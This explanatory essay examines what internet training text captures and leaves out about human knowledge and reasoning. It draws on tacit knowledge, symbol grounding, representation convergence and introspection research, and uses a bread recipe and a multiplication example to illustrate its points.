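# What internet text captures, and what it leaves out, about how people learn and reason

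## How human writing becomes training data

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, it learns to predict existing text, such as web pages, books, computer code, scientific papers and forum arguments. People wrote most of that text for other people to read. Writers leave out a great deal because they don't think to mention it, have no words for it, or have readers who can fill it in. How much they leave out, and how far this limits what a model can learn, are open questions in AI research, with roots in much older arguments about skill, meaning and intelligence.

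### Predicting the next token

The body of text on which developers train a model is its corpus. Before training starts, a program cuts every document in the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word usually gets a token to itself, while a rare one may split into two or three. The model itself consists of billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns input into output. At each point in a document the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. The training program then looks up the probability that the model gave to the token the writer actually used, and turns it into a penalty, the loss:

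loss = −log p(next token | earlier tokens)

If the model gives the right token a probability of 1, the loss is zero. As that probability approaches zero, the loss grows without limit, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

Take a line from a bread recipe, "Knead until the dough is smooth", and suppose for simplicity that each word is one token. The model starts with "Knead" and has to predict the rest. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the sum goes like this:

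| Earlier tokens | Next token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knead | until | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Knead until | the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Knead until the | dough | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Knead until the dough | is | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Knead until the dough is | smooth | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The losses add up to 4.61, an average of 0.92 per token. The five probabilities multiply to 0.01, which is the chance the model gave to this exact continuation, and the total loss is minus the logarithm of that number. The training program then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have lowered the loss, and moves the weight a small step in that direction. Afterwards the model might give "smooth" a probability of 0.30, which would bring the average loss down to 0.88. Developers repeat the procedure across the corpus, many passages at a time, until the text or the computing budget runs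 out.

In this calculation, "smooth" is the right answer only because the writer typed it. If the writer had typed "smoky" by mistake, that would have been the right answer, whatever the dough was like. Still, anything that makes the next word easier to predict lowers the loss. Knowing grammar helps, and so does knowing that bakers knead dough and not batter. Some understanding of what kneading does to flour and water might also help, though theorists disagree about how far training on prediction can make a model acquire it.

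### How much text, and what else

Most current corpora whose size developers publish contain between 15 and 30 trillion tokens. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, had about 15 trillion, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a corpus of 25 trillion for the NVIDIA model of that name. At three quarters of an English word per token, a person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need about 85,000 years to finish the Llama 3 corpus.

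The model does not keep a copy of all this text. Patel worked out that the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 has room for about 0.07 bits per training token. Patel's guest Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, called what the model retains a "hazy recollection" of the documents. This makes any test of a trained model harder to interpret. When a model gets a fact about bread wrong, nobody may have written the fact down, or the model may have lost it in compression.

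The companies with the strongest models are vaguer about size. European Union law requires them to publish summaries of their training data, but the summaries give sizes only in broad ranges, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The top range for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens". OpenAI selected it in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), as did Anthropic for Claude Opus 5 in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026).

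Those summaries also show why the usual shorthand, "trained on the internet", now describes only part of what goes into a leading model. GPT-6 Astra is a multimodal model, meaning that its developers trained it on other media as well as text. Its training data included more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI adds that the recordings are included partly as transcripts, captions or metadata, so an hour of film of a baker at work may reach the model as little more than the words the baker spoke over it. Claude Opus 5's training data included over a billion images but no audio or video. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists text, images, audio and video for the Gemini 3 Pro models. Token counts can also mix media. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* gives a figure of 45 trillion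 tokens for Inkling, an open model from 2026, but that total covers text, images, audio and video, so it isn't directly comparable with a count of text alone.

Some training data never appeared on a web page. All three companies use synthetic data, which other models generate, and OpenAI names its own GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the sources. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Inkling's makers used data from competitors' existing open models in its final training phase, including one from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. OpenAI also worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. Anthropic uses some users' chats and "acquired physical texts", meaning print.

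Pretraining is also only the first stage of training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a small open model, describes a typical sequence. After pretraining, the model goes through a further round called mid-training and practises on longer documents. The developers then train it on sample answers to copy, and on judgements of which answers are better. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and the training program rewards results. If the model writes a computer program and gets a signal about whether the program ran, that signal is information no writer supplied. A 2026 model's success at a task therefore doesn't, by itself, show what the model learned from text. To find that out, researchers need text-only models, or experiments that change one ingredient at a time.

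### Crystallised and fluid

"Crystallised", a term from the psychology of intelligence tests, is a good word for the kind of thinking that ends up in print. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, traces it to a 1943 article by the psychologist Raymond Cattell, who divided adult ability into fluid and crystallised. Fluid ability is the general capacity to see relations between things, familiar or not. It grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallised ability consists of habits "long established in a particular field, originally through the operation of fluid ability", which no longer need insight. People now use the terms more loosely, with fluid intelligence meaning the ability to solve new problems and crystallised intelligence meaning acquired knowledge.

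Brown argues, based on their letters, that Cattell took much of this from Donald Hebb, who had been testing patients after brain surgery. One was a 30-year-old man who had had part of his right temporal lobe removed to treat epilepsy. He scored 1.5 standard deviations above average on language tests but below average on mazes and block puzzles, and he failed one non-verbal test completely. Hebb remarked that the man's conversation and high score on the standard intelligence test could easily have convinced an examiner that nothing was wrong.

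A corpus resembles crystallised ability in that it stores things people once had to work out. Someone who reads a recipe, a theorem or a repair manual can use the result without solving the problem again.

The comparison has limits. Cattell was describing habits in a person, and many of those are never written down. An experienced baker's feel for dough is highly crystallised, but no corpus contains it. Corpora also hold unfinished thinking, such as forum threads in which people guess wrong and strangers correct them. A learner that studies finished results may also become able to do more than repeat them. Karpathy told Patel that pretraining gives a model both knowledge and, from the patterns in all that text, general procedures for solving problems. He calls these procedures a "cognitive core" and would like to keep them while removing much of the knowledge. Recent evidence suggests that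 models can go beyond what anyone has written. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) discusses a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem about polynomial equations. The counterexample came out of work with Anthropic's Fable model in July 2026 and was not in any corpus. It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to pretraining and how much to reinforcement learning.

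### Knowing without telling, and words without things

The baker's feel for dough is an example of tacit knowledge, knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, or cannot. The idea owes most to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, and his best-known statement of it, in the opening of *The Tacit Dimension*, is that "we can know more than we can tell." *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), published a few years earlier, starts with cycling. People who ride perfectly well may have no idea how they keep their balance, or a wrong idea, and it makes no difference to their riding. Polanyi argued that a skilled person relies on many small particulars while attending to the whole that they make up. If they turn their full attention to the particulars, they lose the performance, like a batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball. Polanyi found the same structure in purely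 intellectual work. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to students until they have learnt to apply it at the bedside.

The same article concedes that motion studies can discover some of what a cyclist's muscles do, even though the cyclist could never have reported it. Polanyi thought such studies were always incomplete. Still, an observer with instruments may be able to write down what the person being studied cannot tell, and that account may end up in a corpus. Later scholars split tacit knowledge into several kinds, some much easier to put into words than others.

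Grounding is a connection between words and the things, perceptions or actions they are about. Polanyi observed that definitions of words for outside objects must in the end rely on pointing at examples, and that the learner has to make an intelligent effort to see what the pointing means. A child can learn the word "dough" while kneading it. A text-only model learns the word only from other words, and a multimodal model also gets pictures but can't handle the dough. Grounding is easy to confuse with tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that people have but can't fully put into words. "Sea water tastes salty" puts a piece of knowledge completely into words, yet a reader who has never tasted anything still lacks the grounding for it. A baker's sense of when to stop kneading is tacit, because it comes from plenty of contact with dough but the baker can't put it into words.

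### What a recipe loses

Suppose a baker spends a winter developing a recipe for a wheat loaf and then posts it online. The page lists 500 grams of flour, 350 grams of water, salt, yeast, times and an oven temperature, and includes an instruction to knead the dough until it is smooth. Information is lost in three ways between the baker's kitchen and the training corpus.

A baker who writes down a recipe leaves out much of what they sensed and did. While making their best loaf, the baker held back a splash of water because the flour felt damp, and took the bread out when a knock on the base sounded hollow. In the recipe, the word "smooth" stands in for a change in how the dough drags against the palm over ten minutes. The baker would happily have explained some of these details if asked, but could not have put others into words.

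The page also leaves out the reasoning and the failures. The baker's first nine loaves went wrong. When the third came out dense, the baker blamed the yeast and changed it, got another dense loaf, and only then thought of the cold kitchen. Readers see 350 grams and a two-hour rise, but not why the baker didn't choose 325 grams or one hour. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) treats web text in general as the compressed end product of a much longer thought process. It calls the visible text X and the unwritten thinking behind it, the latent thought, Z. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model the probability of X alone, whereas a person who reads a research paper tries to work back to Z. Ruan and colleagues write Z in ordinary language because people can often express their thoughts that way. That seems right for "the kitchen was too cold", but much less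 obviously right for the drag of dough against a palm. This is a reason to treat undescribed sensation and unwritten reasoning separately, since a method that restores one may not restore the other.

Finally, a lot of knowledge is never published, or is published badly. The best baker in town has never written down a recipe. Another baker posts a recipe for free but keeps the notes on nine failed attempts in a kitchen drawer and puts a fuller version in a paid online course. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company does not collect pages that require a password or a sign-in, and OpenAI describes a similar limit for its own crawler. The free recipe may also be copied by a website that changes 10 grams of salt to 100 and adds a thousand words of padding. Developers filter out some of these bad copies, with mixed success. Money helps more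 with this kind of loss than with the others, since a company can buy books, license archives and pay professionals to write.

With enough text, a learner might recover what any single page leaves out. One page about bread omits nearly everything, but there are many pages about bread, and their authors omit different things. Someone asks a forum why a loaf came out dense, and six people reply. A food scientist measures how dough stretches. Together, these may add up to most of what the baker knew. But more text will not help where every author omits the same thing, whether because it is too obvious to mention or because nobody can put it into words.

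How much a model recovers from text also depends on what counts as recovery. A model might learn that "smooth" tends to follow "the dough is", or learn enough to correctly diagnose a stranger's dense loaf from a description, or learn enough to guide a robot's hands and stop the kneading at the right moment. Most of the evidence concerns the first two, and success at either is weak evidence for the third.

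## Arguments about what can be learned from text alone

Philosophers and computer scientists were arguing about what can be learned from text alone long before chatbots existed. For example, if a learner could read and remember everything bakers have ever written, could it work out what the bakers knew, or even what the word "dough" refers to? Many of the arguments rest on thought experiments, and some hold up better than others when applied to current models.

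### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up a word and finds only more Chinese words to look up. As *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) explains, the search eventually leads back to words the learner has already looked up, and the learner still doesn't know what any of the words mean. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. People can interpret the symbols a computer manipulates, but the meaning is then "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", a phrase quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024).

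Harnad thought a system could escape the circle of defining symbols only by other symbols if some of its symbols were tied to something else, such as stored impressions of how things look or detectors for the features that all members of a category share. It could then learn other symbols from definitions. For example, someone who has seen dough and a ring can learn "bagel" from a sentence. The argument therefore allows for a great deal of learning from text, provided the learner has a starting stock of words from somewhere else. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* examines how large that stock has to be.

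A corpus is also much richer than a dictionary, because it shows words in use. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that Harnad was writing about programs whose symbols were arbitrary shapes and whose rules came from programmers. A language model works with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Training adjusts them until words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors, so "dough" ends up near "batter" and far from "treaty". The vectors are not arbitrary, but they come entirely from text, so how they connect to actual dough is still an open question.

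Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained on text alone cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey. Understanding someone means working out the intent from the expression. Intents are about something outside language, even if it is only a bank account or an imaginary world. Text contains the expressions without the intents, so, they argue, it gives a system no way to learn the relation.

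They illustrate the argument with a highly intelligent octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable and gets very good at predicting B's replies, then cuts the line and pretends to be B. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it, the octopus has no idea what rope or coconuts are, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say a lot. When a bear later chases A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon, the octopus can't give any useful advice.

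The story contains two claims. The first is that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, which still seems right for a text-only model because it cannot see. The second is that the octopus's messages would eventually expose it as an impostor, because people keep having new things to talk about and it would need to memorise endless pairs of messages and replies. The second claim has held up poorly. When Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot gives sensible advice about bears and sticks. It was trained on survival manuals, which the octopus never saw, but Bender and Koller say explicitly that the amount of text makes no difference to their argument.

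They add two smaller tests. In one, a model learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no sample inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program. In the other, it gets English text and a separate set of unlabelled photos, and has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that both tests are unfair, which they attribute to information missing from the training data. However, they concede that real code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that state what another program should output, and that a learner equipped to recognise these would have "partial grounding". The argument is strongest for pure form, but hardly any real corpus is pure form, and this concession applies to a lot of ordinary text. For example, when someone on a baking forum suggests a warmer kitchen and the person with the dense loaf replies that it worked, the thread records a small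 experiment and its result.

It is also hard to say what a model could write that would change Bender and Koller's minds. They say that if systems that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this might show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A better test would be to connect a text-only model to a camera, without giving it any labelled pictures, and see whether it could find the coconut.

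Jacob Browning, a philosopher, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, make a more practical complaint in *AI and the Limits of Language*, a 2022 essay in the magazine *Noema*. They accept that language models understand something, but call the understanding shallow. They argue that language can carry only limited information and works because speakers already share a great deal of knowledge that isn't in words. A system that learns only from language, they conclude, will never come close to human intelligence, however long it trains. LeCun later added an estimate of how much visual data a child takes in. Tests can count against this argument in a way they can't quite count against the octopus argument, because it is about how much text leaves out. If text-only models answered questions about objects, materials and movement as well as people who handle them, Browning and LeCun would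 have to explain how the models learned this from text.

### Meaning without contact

Researchers have been divided for years over what can be learned from text alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey of people working on language processing, in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that meaning depends on pointing at things. Most people picture a postage stamp as a small paper rectangle, but a country could issue stamps made of glass, stamps too small to see, or radio tags that go inside the envelope, and people would still recognise them as stamps. Nobody has considered all these objects in advance, so the objects can't determine the concept. They all share a role: someone pays for a stamp and attaches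 it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. On this view, known as conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. For example, many people can use "force equals mass times acceleration" without being able to say much about what force or mass physically is.

Written text is full of such relations. Piantadosi and Hill argue that text carries clues to them because people's concepts produced the text, just as the Moon's movements carry clues to gravity because gravity produced those movements. They call text a low-dimensional projection of thought and draw a comparison with a physics result in which researchers rebuilt the shape of a system with several dimensions from a record of one. They also mention AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and often leaves correctly shaped gaps for zinc ions, although nobody ever showed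 it a zinc ion.

Piantadosi and Hill allow for gaps in what models learn from text. The octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", what coconuts look like, much as people who talked about water before anyone discovered H₂O lacked part of the role of "water". Most of the role of "treaty" or "justice" may be available in text, but a good part of the role of "smooth", said of dough, depends on touch. Text-only models should therefore match people better on abstract words than on sensory ones. The theory would be doubtful as an account of language models if a model wrote fluently about stamps but its beliefs were disconnected, for instance if learning about a new way to pay did not change what it expected about buying stamps.

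Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that words must connect to things, but argue that a speaker can inherit the connection. People today can refer to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano without having met him because their community has a history of using his name. The strings in a corpus have such histories too, and Mandelkern and Linzen think this may be enough for a model's words to refer. But someone who has only overheard Peano's name can refer to him while knowing almost nothing about him, so even if a model's words do refer, we can conclude little from that about how much the model learns from text.

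Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on theories of representation in which an internal state is about something only if it meets three conditions. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and the state must have acquired the function of tracking the thing through evolution or learning. Without that function, the state could not be wrong. Cells in the visual cortex meet these conditions for edges. Natural selection kept them because they respond to edges, so firing when there is no edge is an error. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models meet comparable conditions, particularly after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes well-rated answers more likely. A model whose internal states matched facts about the world but had no influence on its answers would be evidence against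 their argument.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding pictures or a body to a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for its words to refer to things in the world. They imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person senses and every movement they make over a lifetime. A network trained on millions of these recordings would link the word "dough" to detailed records of how dough feels. But it would still be predicting the next piece of a record produced by other people's lives, as a language model does. Sensory detail and reference are therefore separate matters. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but they treat this as a difference of degree. For understanding what a model can do, that difference probably matters more than whether its words refer.

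### Whether text and pictures lead to the same map

If text carries a lot of information about how the world is organised, models trained on text and models trained on images should arrange things in similar ways. There is some evidence for this. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe tests in which researchers predicted the coordinates of cities from language models' internal vectors better than chance, and more accurately with larger models. They also cite a comparison of 12 text-only models with 14 image-only models, in which a linear rule translated one kind of vector into the other.

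*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and three colleagues, proposes that models' ways of representing the world tend to converge as the models get more capable, whatever they trained on. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows. In Quanta Magazine's account, the models are the prisoners, the real world is outside the cave, and text and images are two of the shadows it casts.

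To measure convergence, researchers take a set of photographs with captions. An image model turns each photo into a vector, and a language model does the same for each caption. For each item the researchers list its k nearest neighbours in each model, and count how many appear on both lists:

alignment = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours ÷ k)

The usual set-up, which *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) explains, uses 1,024 items and compares the ten nearest neighbours of each (k = 10). If four of the ten photos nearest to a photo of a loaf belong to captions that are also among the ten nearest to the loaf's caption, that item scores 0.4. Two models with nothing in common would average about 0.01, and two with identical arrangements would score 1. In Huh and colleagues' results, alignment rises as language models improve, but only reaches 0.16. That is about sixteen times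 chance, but it means the two models share fewer than two neighbours in ten on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

Later tests have narrowed the hypothesis more than they have overturned it. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) compared a broad range of vision and language models and found shared structure that also tracks fine distinctions in human judgements. *Back into Plato's Cave* found that the trend weakens as the pool of candidate neighbours grows. A larger pool makes the test harder because the ten nearest items to a picture of bread could all be sourdough loaves on wooden boards, whereas in a small pool any other picture of bread may count as a neighbour. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the neighbour score also ignores how far apart things are, although the original theory implies that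 distances should agree too. When *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) required closer agreement on distances, the advantage of more capable models shrank. The evidence so far favours a modest version of the hypothesis, in which models increasingly agree about which things are similar but agree less about how similar they are. *From Plato to Aristotle* adds that four studies using different criteria reached conflicting conclusions about the same models.

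*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with one another, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, and finds that they are alike mainly in how they process their input. They are most alike on hard problems that they fail to solve, and some of the resemblance comes from having similar architectures. Two models can therefore represent a question in the same way and still reason about it differently.

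The captions limit what these results can show about text, because the language model receives information that a person has already selected and organised in describing each photo. A high score shows that descriptions of scenes are organised somewhat like the scenes, but it can't show that a model has recovered what the describers left out.

Even if the relations among words perfectly matched the relations among things, a learner might not be able to tell which word goes with which thing. A table of distances between towns fixes the shape of a map, but the mirror image of that map fits the table equally well. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more broadly that structural matches are easy to find, so a match alone cannot establish what a representation is about. How serious this problem is depends on the structures involved. Asymmetric structures fit together in only one way, and Piantadosi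 and Hill cite a system that learned to match words between languages without being given any translations. *From Plato to Aristotle* states the general condition that matching without paired examples works only if each space contains enough information to identify the correspondence.

### What a learner can get from assertions

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formulated part of the octopus dispute mathematically. They started with Bender and Koller's concession about unit tests. A programmer who writes a test usually asserts something true, such as that x equals 3 after being set to 3. Ordinary sentences can also equate two descriptions, as in "this cat is the cat that Mary owns." So Merrill and colleagues asked how much of a language's meaning a learner could work out from assertions that two expressions are equal.

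Merrill and colleagues made the learner's position as favourable as possible. It can consult an oracle, an imaginary source that always answers correctly, instead of waiting for someone to write a helpful sentence. The learner names two expressions and a context, meaning the text before and after, and the oracle answers whether the expressions have the same value there. The learner then has to give each expression an internal label. It succeeds if someone with only the labels and the context, without the oracle, can always tell whether two expressions have the same value. The researchers call this emulation, which is a weaker achievement than knowing what the expressions refer to.

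Their positive result is about languages they call strongly transparent, in which an expression has the same value wherever it is valid. Simple arithmetic is like this. The learner can list all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and compare each new expression with the strings on the list until the oracle says yes:

| New expression | Strings tried, in order | First match |
|---|---|---|
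| 2+2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| 1+3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| 2+3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |

The learner labels each expression with the first equal expression it finds in its search. "2+2" and "1+3" get the same label, so the learner knows they are equal, and "2+3" gets a different one. The search always ends, because in the worst case the learner reaches the expression itself. Merrill and colleagues prove that this procedure works for every strongly transparent language, but it does not show the learner that 4 can be a count of things.

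The method fails when an expression's value can depend on context, as it does with variables in code and pronouns in English. Merrill and colleagues show this with a family of tiny programs. Each program contains a number n, which the learner can see, and a symbol M, whose value is fixed for the whole language but unknown to the learner. The function leq() returns True if n is less than M. The learner has to work out when leq() has the same value as True.

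Suppose the learner asks about programs where n is 1, then 10, then 1,000, and the oracle answers "same" each time. These answers fit an infinite M, for which leq() is always True, but they also fit M = 1,001, for which leq() becomes False once n reaches 1,001. If the learner asks about n = 1,001 and again gets "same", M could still be 1,002. The learner has to stop asking at some point, and wherever it stops, some finite M fits all the answers but leads to a mistake later. Merrill and colleagues describe a similar case in English, where one number is unspecified and a sentence describes another number as less than it.

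This proof of impossibility depends on strict conditions. The learner must be right in every context and must allow for infinitely many values of M. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a maximum, the learner can keep halving the range of possibilities. If n is at most a million, about 20 questions are enough. People don't understand language without errors in infinitely many contexts either. However, no corpus is as helpful as the oracle, since a reader gets only the comparisons that writers chose to make. Merrill and colleagues say that they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect these to be harder, partly because a word like "that" depends on things outside the text. Their result is most useful for showing where the difficulty lies. Text can reveal a lot about which expressions go together, but it stops helping when their meaning depends on something unwritten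 that the available text never determines.

### Two pupils and one answer

The same difficulty arises with reasoning. Two pupils, Ada and Ben, both write "17 x 6 = 102". Ada used column multiplication. She multiplied 7 by 6 to get 42, wrote the 2 and carried the 4, then multiplied 1 by 6 and added the 4 to get 10. Ben added 17 six times. Someone who reads only what they wrote can't tell which pupil used which method.

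This is what statisticians call an identifiability problem. In Ruan and colleagues' notation, with X for the text and Z for the latent thought behind it,

p(X) = Σ p(Z) p(X | Z)

where the sum runs over all the ways of thinking. Each contributes how common it is, p(Z), times how likely it is to produce this text, p(X | Z). Since pretraining targets p(X), it rewards a model for getting Z right only where that helps with X. If every pupil gets the sum right and writes only the answer, then p("17 x 6 = 102") is 1 whether the class is nine-tenths Adas or nine-tenths Bens. A trillion more correct answers would make no difference.

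But real text is messier than this, which helps:

| What the pupil leaves on the page | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 102 | 102 |
| A typical slip | 62 (forgot to carry the 4) | 85 (stopped one 17 short) |
| A draft | 42, with a small 4 carried | 17, 34, 51, 68, 85, 102 |
| An explanation | "I did the sevens first" | "I kept adding 17" |

Suppose each method goes wrong in this way a tenth of the time. If 8% of the pupils in a large class write 62 and 2% write 85, then 80% are using Ada's method. We can learn this proportion from the mistakes but not from the correct answers. For any particular pupil who wrote 102, we still know only that there is an 80% chance they used Ada's method.

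The calculation also assumes that the reader knows how often each method goes wrong. Without those rates, the same figures would also fit a class split evenly between the methods, with Adas making mistakes 16% of the time and Bens 4%. Drafts remove this ambiguity because they show the method whether or not the answer is right. Explanations also help, as long as pupils report accurately what they did. So wrong answers and crossed-out working, which people tend to remove before publishing, can be more useful to a learner than another correct result.

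Further problems also help to distinguish ways of thinking. If a third pupil, Cleo, had memorised the answer to 17 x 6, her text would match Ada's until the teacher set 18 x 7. Two ways of thinking are indistinguishable only if they lead to the same text in every situation the corpus covers. Some probably do. Ada may picture the digits or hear herself say them, and if this never affects what she writes, no amount of her schoolwork will show which she does.

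Piantadosi and Hill's comparison with physics needs a qualification, because rebuilding a whole system from one measurement works only if every part of the system eventually affects that measurement. Much of human thought does affect what people write, often indirectly. For example, bakers who feel dough drag against their palms write that it is "tacky" or "slack", add flour, and complain about wet recipes, so a careful reader can learn something about that feeling. A text-only learner cannot learn about things that have no effect on text, and it may need an enormous amount of text to learn about those that have only a faint effect.

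An unrecoverable Z does not always matter. If Ada's and Ben's methods always give the same answers, a model can use either. The difference matters when someone wants the model to teach Ben, or to solve a problem that only one method handles. The argument would matter much less in practice if models that had seen only finished answers reliably reproduced the steps people take. Some researchers have instead trained models on reconstructed latent thoughts.

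### Copies, ghosts, libraries and experience

Other writers think comparing a model's knowledge with a person's is the wrong place to start. In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley, asks why models that predict the next word became so capable when models that predict the next frame of video did not, even though video surely contains more about the physical world. Levine argues that people had already learned about the world and written down the results, so language models never had to learn about it the way people do. By imitating that writing, the models built "a crude copy of human cognitive processes", which gave them the products of human learning but not the learning algorithm.

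Levine's account fits the recipe example well, since the page about bread gives a reader the result of nine failed loaves but not the ability to learn from nine more. The account also takes a risk in predicting that models trained on video with no human language won't reason as well as language models. If one did, text would no longer look essential. The account would also be weaker if a language model, given raw measurements from a field nobody had written about, learned from them as efficiently as a good scientist.

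Karpathy reaches a similar view by comparing models with animals. A zebra runs after its mother minutes after birth, he told Patel, so evolution must have built in most of what it needs. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate internet documents, and Karpathy thinks the result is more like a ghost than an animal. *speaking with ghosts* quotes a post in which he calls such models "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents". He described pretraining to Patel as "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which other kinds of training can work. Patel objected that evolution passes on a way of finding knowledge, not the knowledge itself, since about three gigabytes of DNA can't specify every connection in a brain. Karpathy partly agreed, but held that pretraining supplies both the knowledge and a way of finding it.

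If Karpathy is right, models should do worst where the internet has the least to imitate, and he said in October 2025 that agents were not very good there. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which came nine months later, is hard to reconcile with any strong version of this claim. It is easier to reconcile with Karpathy's own version, because he always expected reinforcement learning to add something to what models learn by imitation. A clean test would need a model trained only by imitation, without reinforcement learning.

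Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that people should stop thinking of large models as minds. Farrell summarizes the argument in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, where he describes the models as cultural and social technologies rather than "intelligent, autonomous agents". The *Science* article compares them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, a model can be assessed like a library, by looking at what information it contains, who can find it, and how it affects what people do. Omissions in web text are then flaws in the collection, and the people who compile it might fix some of them.

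Comparing a model to a library works well for pretraining, but in reinforcement learning a model tries things out, which a library doesn't do. Calling a system a "technology" in Farrell and colleagues' sense explains less about it as more of its useful knowledge comes from its own attempts rather than from other people's records.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, argues that human data is running out as a source of progress and that a system which only imitates people will struggle to surpass them. They suggest that a model trained to imitate the thinking of several thousand years ago might have explained physics through spirits, and that to do better it would have had to make predictions and see them fail. They want agents to learn mostly from long streams of their own actions and the consequences.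 In Patel's sympathetic version of Sutton's position, animals learn this way, making sense of the world without any language to build on.

Karpathy's experience at OpenAI counts against the strongest form of this argument. Years before ChatGPT, he worked on an agent that was supposed to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys more or less at random and almost never earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Current agents do the same job much better, and Karpathy attributes this to the language model that developers now train first. If an agent learned to use a computer equally well from its own experience alone, at a reasonable cost, that would show that the text was helpful but not necessary.

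## Studies of what people can put into words

Ada's explanation of how she multiplied 17 by 6 helps a learner only if she knows what she did and reports it accurately. The same is true of web pages where people explain why they bought a camera, how they fixed a boiler or how they found a proof. Since the 1970s, psychologists have checked such reports in controlled experiments, and sociologists have studied what happens when one laboratory tries to repeat another's work from a written description.

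### Reasons people give afterwards

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a series of small experiments on whether people can say what influenced them. In one, 52 passers-by took part in what they thought was a consumer survey, examining four pairs of nylon stockings and saying which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered when the interviewers asked about it directly.

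In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon". Later they had to name a detergent, and the pair made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight cues of this kind, memorising the pairs raised the rate of expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers with reasons such as "My mother uses Tide".

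Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who answer a "why" question mostly apply a general theory about what causes such behaviour, rather than looking back at their own thinking. They are right when the theory happens to be right. In a third experiment that supports this, students read a passage from a John Updike novel, some of them without a description of a messy crib. Leaving out the description made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact. Yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted almost the same effect. If people often explain themselves this way, many explanations in a corpus record what their writers believe usually causes behaviour, which may differ from what caused their own behaviour.

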